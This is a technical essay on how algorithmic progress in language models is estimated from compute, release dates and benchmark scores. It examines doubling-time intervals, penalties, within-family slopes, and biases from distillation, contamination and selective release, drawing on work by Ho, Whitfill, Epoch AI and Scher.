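This happened when Ho and colleagues tried to measure how fast models other than transformers had improved. They had estimated that the transformer architecture was worth about a sevenfold increase in compute. Removing the transformers left 127 models. The central estimate was a doubling time of 8.8 months, with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. The published version has a 90% interval from −11.7 to 8.0 months.

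These are misleading if read as ordinary ranges. The preprint's interval includes a doubling time of one month, which would mean a 4,096-fold gain every year, and a doubling time of zero, which would mean infinitely fast progress. Yet it excludes a doubling time of 100 months and an infinite doubling time, which would mean no progress at all. Converted back into rates, the interval includes everything above 0.24 and everything below −0.27, but excludes the rates near zero between them.

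The interval shows that the rate may be zero. Its endpoints are percentiles of the bootstrap results, so at least 2.5% of the preprint's samples had a negative doubling time, which means a negative rate. A 95% interval for the rate must therefore extend to zero or below. In the published version, at least 5% of the samples had a negative rate, so the 90% interval for the rate also includes zero. The range from −11.7 to 8.0 is not evidence that progress without transformers was faster than a doubling every 8 months.

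The problem is easier to see if algorithms in the invented dataset add only 0.05 to performance each year instead of 0.2, with everything else unchanged. The true rate b/k is then 0.25. The table shows the intervals an analyst would get if the estimates exactly equaled the true values.

| Quantity reported | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate, b/k | 0.25 | −0.09 to 0.80 |
| Annual efficiency gain | 1.28× | 0.91× to 2.2× |
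| Doubling time, from percentiles | 33 months | −300 to 360 months |

The first two rows show that efficiency probably improved, but may not have, and that it almost certainly did not improve more than 2.2-fold a year. The last row comes from the same data but shows almost none of this. Gains of up to 2.2-fold a year correspond to doubling times of 10 months or more, but the last row's interval also includes every doubling time between 0 and 10 months.

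The interval for the rate comes from Fieller's method, a standard way to put limits on a ratio. The analyst takes a candidate rate r and calculates b − rk from the estimates. If r is the true rate, the result should differ from zero only because of estimation error. Its variance is

variance of b − 2r × (covariance of b and k) + r² × (variance of k)

and the interval contains every r for which b − rk lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero. The formula includes the covariance, which matters here because the errors in b and k have a correlation of −0.95. A bootstrap of b/k gives nearly the same interval when k is clearly above zero. When k itself might be zero, Fieller's interval can be unlimited, which correctly indicates that the data can't put a limit on the rate.

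Rates are also easier to average. Erdil and Besiroglu's rate of 1.01 corresponds to a doubling time of 8.2 months, but the mean doubling time over their bootstrap samples is 8.95 months, partly because the few samples with slow progress have very long doubling times, which raise the mean.

### Choosing between equations by their predictions

One standard remedy for imprecise coefficients is to try many equations and keep whichever predicts best. Ho and colleagues tested 15 equations with six penalty strengths each, for a total of 90 specifications. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the equation to all models but one, predicts the remaining model, and repeats this for every model in the dataset.

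The equation clearly predicts better when it allows for algorithmic progress. In the published version, the preferred equation has an average squared error of about 0.047 in cross-validation with its best penalty, while the same equation without time terms has 0.063. Dropping only one of the two time terms does not reduce accuracy. The error is 0.046 if all progress comes from better use of parameters and 0.047 if it all comes from better use of data, so cross-validation cannot be used to tell which kind of progress occurred. Rival equations in which the scaling slopes differ by architecture or change over time mostly reach an R² between 0.88 and 0.91, against 0.91 for the preferred equation.

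The ranking is also unstable. When each equation uses its best penalty, the preferred equation ranks second of 15 by the prediction errors in the preprint, but eleventh by those in the published version. Ho and colleagues kept it because it predicts nearly as well as the best equation, has fewer coefficients and gives a single rate of progress for all three sets of text. These are sensible reasons, but they do not make its doubling time more accurate.

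The equation closest to the working model uses total compute in place of parameters and data. It gave a compute slope of only 0.004 and doubling times of 1 to 5 months. Ho and colleagues reject it because it implies that a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens would be as good as a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens. That is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on the data. They also say that the equation predicts far worse than all the others. This was true in the preprint, where its error was 0.72, but the claim remains in the published version, where its error is 0.055, lower than that of the equations without algorithmic progress.

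The invented dataset shows why predictions are weak evidence about k. Suppose one analyst uses the true k of 0.20, which gives a doubling time of 8.3 months, and another uses 0.25, which gives 16 months. Both have the correct total trend. If new models scatter around the trend like the old ones, the expected squared error is 0.0400 for the first analyst and 0.0416 for the second, and the R² values are 0.948 and 0.945. In a test on 100 new models, the second analyst would have the lower error about one time in six. If the second analyst used 0.225 instead, with a doubling time of 11 months, this would happen nearly one time in three.

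### What a penalty does

Another remedy is to penalize large coefficients, which prevents extreme estimates when the data barely constrain them. In Erdil and Besiroglu's first attempts, widely separated sets of coefficients fitted the data about equally well, and the estimated effect of extra training data was unrealistic in around 5% of bootstrap samples. They eliminated the competing solutions by giving every coefficient a prior distribution centred on zero, which amounts to penalizing its square, and chose the strength of the penalty by cross-validation.

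The penalty removed the competing solutions without adding any evidence about which one was right. This is clearest when compute follows the release date exactly, because all pairs of k and b with a total trend of 0.482 then fit equally well, and even a tiny penalty determines which pair is selected. A penalty on the sum of the squares selects the pair closest to zero, k = 0.227 and b = 0.161, whatever the true values are. That pair gives a doubling time of 11.7 months, but the same penalty gives 2.2 months if the analyst measures compute in powers of ten instead of natural logs.

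| Penalty on | Compute in natural logs | Compute in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | doubling time of 11.7 months | doubling time of 2.2 months |
| Sum of absolute values | no algorithmic progress | no effect of compute |

The answer here depends on the choice of logarithm, which has nothing to do with AI. The second row is relevant because Ho and colleagues used a penalty on absolute values, which tends to set some coefficients to exactly zero. Real data have off-trend variation, so a weak penalty influences the fit much less than in this extreme case. But it still has the most influence along the line of nearly equal fits, where the data have the least. A penalty adds information only if it pulls k towards a value that someone has measured in another way, such as by training the same kind of model at several sizes.

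Choosing the penalty strength by cross-validation can't fix this, because the error for the published version's preferred equation stays between 0.047 and 0.048 at all six strengths, including zero.

### Before and after a cutoff year

To test whether algorithmic progress sped up, Ho and colleagues let its rate change at the start of a chosen year and tried every year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the cutoff in each case, but the difference was large only for 2017. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speedup and that their method could easily miss a smaller one.

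Splitting the invented dataset into two three-year periods, with a single k for both, gives the change in b a standard error of 0.046. The time slope would have to change by about 0.09, nearly half its value, to be distinguishable from noise. Because the two periods share one k, an error in k shifts both doubling times, so comparing the periods does not help determine either doubling time. If compute growth had changed at the cutoff, that would help identify k, but only if we assume that algorithms kept improving at the same pace.

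### The 22,000-fold gain

Ho and colleagues extrapolate a 22,000-fold gain for 2014 to 2023 from a doubling time of 7.5 months, which gives 14.4 doublings in nine years. Small differences in the doubling time compound. The gain would be about 7,400-fold at the preprint's 8.4 months and about 210,000-fold at the published version's 6.1 months. At the ends of the 90% interval across equations, 22.5 and 1.7 months, it would be 28-fold and about 10^19-fold.

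No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Observing the full gain directly would require a 2014 model and a 2023 model that perform equally well, with the newer one using 22,000 times less compute. If the 2014 model had used 10^18 FLOP, the 2023 model would have to use about 5 × 10^13. That is some 8,000 times less than the tenth percentile of compute in the dataset, and researchers in 2023 had little reason to publish such tiny models. If the 2023 model had used 10^22 FLOP, the 2014 model would have needed 2 × 10^26, about four times the compute of Gemini Ultra.

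Without either kind of model, the regression has to link many shorter comparisons. Models from 2017 may match those from 2014 with less compute, and models from 2020 may match those from 2017, but each comparison is at a higher level of compute than the last. Multiplying the gains is valid only if each improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Ho and colleagues doubt this, and say their work gives no compelling evidence that very small models using every modern method can match much larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues have since tested the 22,000-fold figure experimentally.

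The more direct comparisons in the paper cover only a few years. In the published version, the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a language model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, and the compute needed to match a later model, ALiBi, halved every 16.6 months. Over nine years, the first rate would give a gain of about 600-fold and the second about 90-fold. Ho and colleagues do not rely on these halving times, because there are few suitable models and the result depends on the reference model. In the preprint, the same method gave 14.9 months for Megatron-LM and 5.9 months for GPT-2, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-3.

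## Estimating the effect of compute within model families

One way around the correlation between compute and date is to compare models that came out together. Developers often release several sizes of the same model, and the members of such a family share a release date and nearly the same algorithms and data. For any two of them, the baseline and the time term in the working equation are equal and cancel:

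difference in performance = k × (difference in log compute) + difference in error

All the variation in compute within a family is therefore off-trend, and the estimate of k no longer depends on separating compute from date.

Suppose that one developer in the invented dataset trains four models with the same recipe, each with four times the compute of the next smaller one. Log compute then has a standard deviation of 1.55 within the family, about twice the off-trend spread of 0.80 among the 100 models. The standard error of k is σ/(√4 × 1.55). If each score has an independent error of 0.2, as in the rest of the dataset, the standard error is 0.065, larger than the 0.025 from all 100 models. But much of a model's error comes from its developer's data and know-how, which the four models share, so that part cancels too. If an error of only 0.05 remains, the standard error falls to 0.016, which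 is smaller than the 0.025 from the whole dataset.

### From a slope to a rate of progress

In their 2025 study of combined benchmarks, Ho and colleagues assign each model a number for capability and each benchmark a number for difficulty. They assume that a model's result on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as capability minus difficulty increases. They fit these numbers to 1,324 results from 179 models, without using compute or release dates.

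For each family, they plot the capability score against log compute and take the slope of the line as k. They then average k across families and subtract k × log compute from each model's score. The remainder is the model's algorithmic quality, the part of its score that compute doesn't explain. The yearly rise in algorithmic quality among frontier models is b, and the annual efficiency gain is exp(b/k), as before.

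For example, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. GPT-5 scores 2.65 and used about a fifth of Grok 4's compute, or roughly 10^26 FLOP. With k at 0.168, the fivefold increase in compute accounts for 0.27 of the 1.05 improvement. The remaining 0.78 is a rise in algorithmic quality over 2.4 years, or 0.32 a year. This is equivalent to algorithms becoming 6.9 times as efficient each year.

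The same arithmetic gives only 2.6 times a year with Grok 4 in place of GPT-5, because Grok 4 used 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scored 2.51. Grok 4 and GPT-5 came out about a month apart. A trend through many frontier models averages out some of these differences between developers.

### The three LLaMA families

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. They then had enough data on three families, all from Meta, with four models each. The brackets in the table contain 95% intervals.

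| Family | k | b, per year | Annual gain, capability frontier | Annual gain, frontier of algorithmic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.48) | 5× (2 to 10) | 8× (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 (0.05 to 0.47) | 4× (1 to 10) | 4× (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 (0.24 to 0.49) | 20× (7 to 50) | 30× (20 to 40) |

The capability frontier consists of the models that had the highest score when they were released. The frontier of algorithmic quality consists of the models that had the highest algorithmic quality when they were released, so it can include small, efficient models and leave out a model that set a record score mainly through compute. Which models belong to it also depends on k. If the value used for k is 0.05 too low, every tenfold increase in compute adds 0.12 to a model's apparent quality, which favours the largest models.

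The average k is 0.168. With that value, algorithmic quality at the capability frontier rises by 0.297 a year, so efficiency improves by a factor of about 6 a year. The intervals for the three families together span factors of 1 to 50. At the frontier of algorithmic quality, the central estimate is a factor of 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

The interval for each family is too narrow. Ho and colleagues calculate it from the scatter of algorithmic quality around its trend, with k fixed at the family's value, so it leaves out the error in a slope fitted to only four models. The large differences between the rows are a better guide to that error. For the same frontier models, the estimate is 4 times a year with LLaMA 2 and 20 times a year with LLaMA 3.1.

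### Estimates that use more models

Ho and colleagues also estimated k in three other ways. In one, they included distilled models, which added one more family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a k of 0.15. The average k fell slightly, to 0.1625, and the estimated efficiency gain was about 5× a year.

Ho and colleagues also fitted a single line through all the models with known compute, ignoring family and release date. This gave a k of 0.22, with a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.24, and an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year (1.1 to 6.5) at the capability frontier. The interval for k is narrow because the line uses many more models, but the estimate has the omitted variable bias described earlier, as they point out.

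The remaining estimate comes from regressing capability on log compute and release date together, as in the working equation. It gives a b of 0.37 and an efficiency gain of about 20× per year, with an interval from 7× to 40×. Together these imply a k of about 0.12. Ho and colleagues use this regression only as a check, because compute and algorithms are probably highly correlated.

The last two estimates show how correlated log compute and release date are. When a regression leaves out the date, its estimate of k rises by b times the average delay in release associated with one more unit of log compute. If both regressions used the same models, k rose from 0.12 to 0.22 with a b of 0.37, so the delay is about a quarter of a year. It would be two thirds of a year if every model followed a trend of g = 1.5. With that growth rate, the correlation between log compute and date would be only about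 0.6, compared with 0.95 in the invented dataset. This regression therefore has a more serious problem than imprecision, which is that much of its off-trend variation comes from comparing different developers, whose algorithms may differ along with their compute.

### One total trend behind the different answers

The benchmark study's estimates range from 2.7 to 20 times a year, but the total trend is nearly the same in all of them. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year. Subtracting the central estimate of b, 0.297, leaves 0.253 for compute. Dividing that by a k of 0.168 gives g = 1.51, which means compute grew 4.5 times a year. This rate is calculated from the study's central estimate, not measured separately. It lies between the measured rates of 4.1 times a year for notable models and about 5 for the largest ones.

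With g rounded to 1.50, the identity for the efficiency gain becomes b/k = 0.55/k − 1.50. The table compares the result with the gains that Ho and colleagues report. Those gains are for the capability frontier, except the one from the regression on both variables, which uses all models.

| Source of k | k | Reported annual gain | Gain from the identity | Doubling time from the identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
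| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 22× | 2.7 months |
| Regression on compute and date | 0.12 (implied) | 20× | 22× | 2.7 months |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.15 | 8× | 8.7× | 3.8 months |
| Average of the LLaMA families | 0.168 | 6× | 5.9× | 4.7 months |
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5× | 4.7× | 5.3 months |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 3.5× | 6.7 months |
| All models, no date | 0.22 | 2.7× | 2.7× | 8.3 months |

For most rows, this agreement follows from arithmetic. Subtracting k × log compute from the scores of the same frontier models lowers their trend by gk, whatever k is, so these rows can't confirm one another. The regression on both variables could have implied a different total, but its coefficients also give 0.37 + 1.50 × 0.12 = 0.55.

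The disagreement is therefore mostly about k. Ten times the compute adds 0.28 to a model's score at the lowest value of k and 0.51 at the highest. The first is a little less than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, and the second is a little less than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

The growth rate of compute matters much less. Using 4.1 or 5 times a year instead of 4.5 changes every efficiency gain in the table by about 10%. The total trend matters more, because its 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year gives gains from 3.2 to 12 times a year with k at 0.168. That range is still narrower than the one from 3.5 to 22 that results from changing k from 0.20 to 0.12.

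### The same method applied to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families to estimate how compute affects METR's time horizons. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark results, but they also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, less carefully than METR normally does.

They fitted one slope to 30 data points, with a separate constant for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after removing the constants. This suggests that compute has a similar effect in two families with different algorithms, but the evidence is weaker than 30 independent points would provide, because each model appears once for every benchmark.

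The slope is about 0.454, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. This slope and the trend in time horizons together give the b/k of 1.265 reported earlier, which means efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year. The doubling time for efficiency is 6.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 12.5 months.

A gain of 3.5 times a year is well below the 20 times a year that Ho and colleagues get from LLaMA 3.1, though both studies use that family. The difference comes mainly from the total trend, not from k. Ho and colleagues found that one unit of capability corresponds to 3.69 units of log time horizon, so a slope of 0.454 converts to a k of 0.12 on their scale, the same as their k for LLaMA 3.1. The conversion is rough because the relationship explains 85% of the variation in time horizons.

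To find the total trend, we need the growth rate of compute in the time-horizon study. Tadepalli uses that study's figure that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in time horizons. If 1.265 is 46% of the growth in effective compute, the remaining 1.49 is physical compute, growing by a factor of 4.4 a year. Multiplying the sum of the two growth rates by 0.454 gives a trend of 1.25 log units a year, which doubles the time horizon every 6.7 months. This is 0.34 units a year on the capability scale, compared with 0.55 in the benchmark study.

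The gap is probably due largely to the different periods covered. METR's data begin in 2019, while the main analysis by Ho and colleagues begins in 2023, and their trend falls to 0.42 when they add earlier models. Progress has been faster recently, and according to Tadepalli, METR found that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. With the same slope and compute growth, that trend would imply an efficiency gain of about 16 times a year instead of 3.5.

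Tadepalli combines the faster trend since 2023 with the 46% share from the longer period, which is correct only if the contributions of compute and algorithms grew in proportion. If compute kept growing 4.4 times a year, algorithms would account for about 65% of the recent trend. The difference barely affects Tadepalli's conclusions, because the simulations cover shares from 31% to 71% and the result depends little on the share.

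### Distillation within a family

Estimating the effect of compute from the slope within a model family assumes that all members share a training recipe. Distillation is the most common violation of this assumption. A developer may train the largest model from scratch and use its outputs to train the smaller ones. The smaller models then perform better than their own compute would allow, so the line fitted to the family is too flat and the estimate of k is too low.

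Suppose this happens in the invented family of four, where the true k is 0.20. The developer distills only the smallest model, which helps it as much as a fourfold increase in compute would. That model's score rises by 0.28, and the family's slope falls to 0.14. With the total trend fixed at 0.482, the estimated efficiency gain is 7.6 times a year instead of the true 2.7, and the estimated doubling time falls from 8.3 months to 4.1.

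Some developers disclose distillation. The French company Mistral AI offers its Ministral 3 models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters. According to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), Mistral AI made all three from a model with 24 billion parameters by repeatedly removing parts of it and training each smaller version to imitate the original. A slope fitted to these models would therefore mostly measure how well that procedure works.

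Other models are harder to classify. Whitfill and colleagues chose Qwen 2.5 because they believed its developers had used little distillation, but Ho and colleagues include it only when they relax their rule against models that were distilled or trained heavily on synthetic data (text written by other models). They say that developers often don't disclose such details, and that even OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. They also could not find a clear threshold for how much synthetic data should exclude a model.

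Ho and colleagues know of no distillation in the smaller LLaMA 3.1 models, though undisclosed distillation could explain the family's low k. They are suspicious of the estimate but found no strong reason to exclude it. A reader's comment on the blog post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* mentions a widespread belief that Meta used a lot of compute on the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, to make up for inefficient algorithms. This inefficiency would flatten the slope only if it was worse in the largest model than in the smaller ones, and the comment gives no evidence on whether it was.

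### Using the same data for every size

The members of a family can share a recipe and still scale differently from frontier models. Meta trained Llama 3 models of every size on the same text, so the 405-billion-parameter model is about 50 times larger than the 8-billion-parameter model but was trained on no more data. Frontier developers have probably kept the ratio of data to parameters closer to constant across generations. Whitfill and colleagues suggest this difference may be why their time horizons level off among the largest models.

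In the scaling law from the previous section, one part of the loss depends on parameters and the other on data. For a fixed amount of text, one model size is best. Models below that size have plenty of data for their parameters, so making them larger reduces the loss faster than increasing parameters and data together would. Above that size, models are increasingly limited by the shortage of data, and the benefit of extra compute falls. The slope of a family trained on one dataset can therefore be too high if most of its models are below the best size, or too low if most are above it.

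Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this with the Chinchilla formula, a published scaling law. They calculated the loss that each model should reach with its parameters and data, then replaced its actual compute with the least compute that could reach the same loss if parameters and data were optimally balanced. The single slope then explained 94.9% of the variation, up from 90.6%, so the correction removed nearly half of the unexplained variation. Some levelling off remained, and a curve fitted the data even better. Ho and colleagues used actual compute for their LLaMA slopes.

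### From a few open families to the frontier

Three families are a very small sample. If we treat their slopes of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12 as independent draws from a wider population of families, the average has a standard error of 0.024. With only three observations, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side, so it runs from 0.06 to 0.27. With a total trend of 0.55, this range corresponds to efficiency gains of between 1.7 times and more than 1,000 times a year. The upper figure is implausible, but these three slopes alone can't rule it out.

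All three families also come from Meta, but the study applies their average k to models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and others. If those companies' methods make better use of additional compute than Meta's did, their k is higher, and the true efficiency gain is smaller than the family method suggests. Whitfill and colleagues warn that their slope may not apply beyond the two families they studied. Better algorithms may also change k, which would make the gain depend on the amount of compute.

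Comparing models from different families would provide more data, but it reintroduces the differences in recipe that the method is designed to remove. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the accuracy of base models, which have had only pre-training, often fails to rise with compute across families, although the best performance developers reach after further training rises consistently. The paper also separates benchmark results into several underlying abilities and finds that only the first rises clearly with pre-training compute. The value of k may therefore depend on which abilities the benchmarks emphasize.

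Work from 2026 still relies on the 2025 slopes. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a slope of 6.5 points per unit of natural log compute on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled and regularly updated version of Ho and colleagues' capability score. At that slope, ten times the compute raises the score by about 15 points. They consider the slope one of the best-measured quantities in their model, but note that it assumes algorithms help equally at every scale.

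The same paper lists estimates of the yearly efficiency gain of 3, 3.5 and 10 times. With a slope of 6.5 and compute growing 4.5 times a year, these would make the index rise by about 17, 18 and 25 points a year. The highest estimate can therefore fit the same observed trend as the other two only if the slope is lower. Because each estimate of the efficiency gain depends on the slope used to produce it, a forecaster should not take the two from different studies.

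The estimate of 10 times a year is Anson Ho's best guess, published by Epoch AI in February 2026, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It covers all training, including post-training, so it is not directly comparable with the family estimates. On the common trend of 0.55, it would correspond to a k of about 0.145, and its interval to a range from 0.25 down to 0.10, which is wider than the full range of slopes in the benchmark study.

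Newer families could narrow this range if their developers trained every size from scratch and published the compute and data for each. Cunningham and colleagues say compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain, and they want companies to publish the figures and efficiency to be measured at several scales. Measurements at several scales would test whether one value of k is enough.

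## Adding small recent models

Few developers publish a suitable model family, but many publish a single small model. A recent small model combines new algorithms with the compute of an earlier period, so it lies far off the compute trend and can provide a lot of information about k. Comparing it with old models that used the same amount of compute also shows the effect of algorithms directly. An old model with unusually high compute is just as informative, but such models are rare because they were expensive to train at the time.

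### Five small models in the invented dataset

Suppose the analyst adds five models from the end of the six years, each with a hundredth of the compute that its date predicts. Their u is −ln 100, or −4.61, while a typical distance from the trend among the first 100 models is 0.80. The standard error of k depends on the sum of the squared values of u, which is 64.5 for the first 100. Each new model has a u² of 21.2, but the analyst also has to refit the compute trend, which bends towards the new models. For m models added at the same point, the sum rises by

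m × u² / (1 + mh), where h = 1/n + (t − mean of t)² / (n × variance of t)

Here h is 0.04, so the sum rises by 106/1.2, or 88.4, to 152.9. The standard error of k falls from 0.025 to 0.016. The analyst would need about 137 more ordinary models, scattered around the trend like the first 100, to get the same reduction.

Suppose the developers of the five small models distilled them from stronger models without disclosing it. The distillation raises each score by 0.3 units, as much as a 4.5-fold increase in compute would.

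| Dataset | Estimate of k | Standard error | 95% range | Annual efficiency gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 models | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.151 to 0.249 | 2.7× | 8.3 months |
| With five small models | 0.200 | 0.016 | 0.168 to 0.232 | 2.7× | 8.3 months |
| With five distilled small models | 0.162 | 0.016 | 0.131 to 0.194 | 4.9× | 5.2 months |

The last range is narrower than the first, but it excludes the true value of 0.200. The typical error in k, counting both noise and bias, rises from 0.025 to 0.041, so the analyst would have done better without the five models. These models improve the estimate only if their undisclosed advantage is below about 0.15 units, which is roughly the gain from doubling compute.

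Small recent models have leverage, meaning their extreme position gives them a strong influence on the fitted line. This doesn't make them instruments for compute, as people sometimes call them. In econometrics, an instrument affects performance only by changing compute. Leverage depends only on a model's date and compute, so we can't use it to tell whether the reason a model is small also affected its score. In the example, that reason did affect the scores, because the developers distilled only the small models.

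### Distillation

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gathers evidence on how much distillation helps, including results from a set of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. For these models, distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH, a test of competition math problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, while R1 itself scored 97.3% and 71.5%. An analyst who added that small model to a dataset would get very different values of k from the two tests.

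The gains are smaller across a broad range of tasks. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper bound for that case. Its overall guess is that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold. In the invented dataset, adding the small models does more harm than good even when the saving is only a little over twofold.

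*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* counts the contribution of teacher models, the stronger models used in distillation, as part of a developer's own efficiency. It estimates that Nvidia and Microsoft are the most efficient developers, about 60 times as efficient as small developers. Epoch AI cites Microsoft's Phi models as an example of what synthetic data can add to distillation. Some of that 60-fold advantage may therefore come from compute that other models used.

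To check for distillation, an analyst can look for a named teacher in the developer's technical report. If the report doesn't mention one, the right entry is "unknown", not "none". Another method is to compare the words and phrases that different models overuse, since a model trained on another's outputs tends to overuse the same ones. Epoch AI describes one such analysis, which suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but Epoch is unsure how much weight to give it.

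Whether to exclude distilled models depends on the question. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability, but it doesn't let a developer reach a new capability with the compute of today's largest training run, as Epoch AI points out. A regulator who worries that others could copy today's best models with little compute should include distilled models, while someone forecasting the frontier should leave them out.

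### Synthetic data and the compute behind it

Analysts usually count only the compute used to train the small model. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, using 3% of the training compute. If we add the compute used to train BERT, the total is 103% of BERT's training compute.

*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026), a study of small language models, uses a formula that includes the cost of running the teacher:

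C = 6 × N_s × D + 2 × N_t × D + 2 × N_s × D_gen

N_s and N_t are the student's and teacher's parameter counts, D is the number of training tokens, and D_gen is the number of tokens the student generates during training. The teacher term applies when the teacher scores every training sequence. It exceeds the student's own training compute when the teacher is more than three times as large as the student. For a student with 1 billion parameters and a teacher with 70 billion, the first two terms are 6D and 140D (in billions), which add up to about 24 times the usual figure. The formula leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

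Developers can also have the teacher generate a dataset once and train many students on it. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), which measured the energy used in distillation, reused each synthetic dataset across student sizes and training settings. The generation compute per student depends on how many students share the data, so an analyst should record the total generation compute and the number of students.

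*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting data curation and teacher models, and recommends leaving out open resources. Leaving them out may suit a regulator, but it would be a mistake when measuring efficiency if the open resource is a dataset written by a much stronger model.

In the invented example, counting all the compute would solve the problem if the missing compute matched the advantage. Each small model's compute would rise 4.5-fold, the estimate of k would return to 0.200, and the standard error would be 0.020, still better than 0.025. The two won't match this neatly in real distillation, but an analyst can calculate k with each compute figure and see how much the results differ.

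### Benchmark targeting and test contamination

Developers can train a model for the tests it will be judged on. This would change only the baseline a if it raised all scores equally, but it would increase b if developers did it more over time. It biases k when small models benefit more than large ones, and Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are tuned to benchmarks more often. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, often do worse than you would expect from their scores on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge.

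To look for benchmark targeting, Ho and colleagues (2025) compared models' capability scores on nine benchmarks that AI companies had reported results for with their scores on ten that the companies hadn't. The models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported set. This difference wasn't statistically significant, since random splits of the benchmarks often gave differences of similar size. But with their k of 0.168, 0.12 units equals the gain from doubling compute, so the test can't rule out an effect large enough to matter. The test also averages over all models, so to check for bias in k, an analyst should repeat it separately for small and large models.

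Mathematics seems especially easy to target. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that, after accounting for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th when performance is measured on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On the hardest level of MATH, the ratio is 186. The paper suggests that some developers targeted mathematics.

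Test contamination means that the test's questions and answers were in the training data, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a tenth of a test has leaked and models have memorized the leaked answers. A model that would otherwise score 15% now scores 23.5%, while one that would score 80% now scores 82%. In the MMLU-Pro study, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer. By that measure, the leak helps the weaker model as much as a fivefold increase in compute would, but helps the stronger one less than a 1.5-fold increase would. Equal contamination can therefore flatten the relationship between compute and performance and make k too low. The best check is to test the models on questions that were written after their training data ended or that have stayed private.

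### Long training and selective release

Some developers train small models on far more text than would be efficient, because a small model takes less compute to run. This biases k upwards, unlike distillation. For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. By the Chinchilla formula, a model with 26 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens would reach the same loss with half the compute. If the five invented models had used twice as much compute as they needed in this way, with no distillation, the estimated efficiency gain would be 2.2 times a year instead of 2.7.

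The Chinchilla correction that Whitfill and colleagues applied to model families also works for single models if the developer publishes parameter and token counts separately. A model that is both distilled and trained for very long may fall close to the true line because the two errors happen to cancel, but the analyst shouldn't rely on that.

Developers also choose which models to release. A small training run is cheap enough to repeat, so a company can train five versions and release the best. If the versions' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, like the errors in the invented dataset, the best of five will on average be 0.23 above the mean. Adding five small models, each picked this way, would raise the estimated efficiency gain to 4.2 times a year, even without distillation. Large models go through less of this selection because few companies can afford to train five and discard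 four. An analyst can ask how many full runs preceded the release, though developers seldom say. Including every documented small model from a source also helps, because the well-known ones are often well known for scoring well.

### The estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

The best-known estimate that relies on small recent models comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (December 2025), by Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher measured how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of capability fell between 2023 and 2025.

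Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's database and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), he listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line to their log compute over time, and its slope gave the yearly fall in compute. This avoids estimating k, but each line depends on very few models.

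| Score to reach | Models on the line | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× |

The median over all thresholds is 16 times a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. Scher also averages the slopes, using weights he chose by judgement, and gets 57, which he rounds to 60, a halving time of 2 months. Taking other evidence into account, he expects about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

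Readers raised several objections. One reader argued that the result came mainly from two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the weighted average became 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader accepted that this claim was wrong, but still thought the change was large for only two models.

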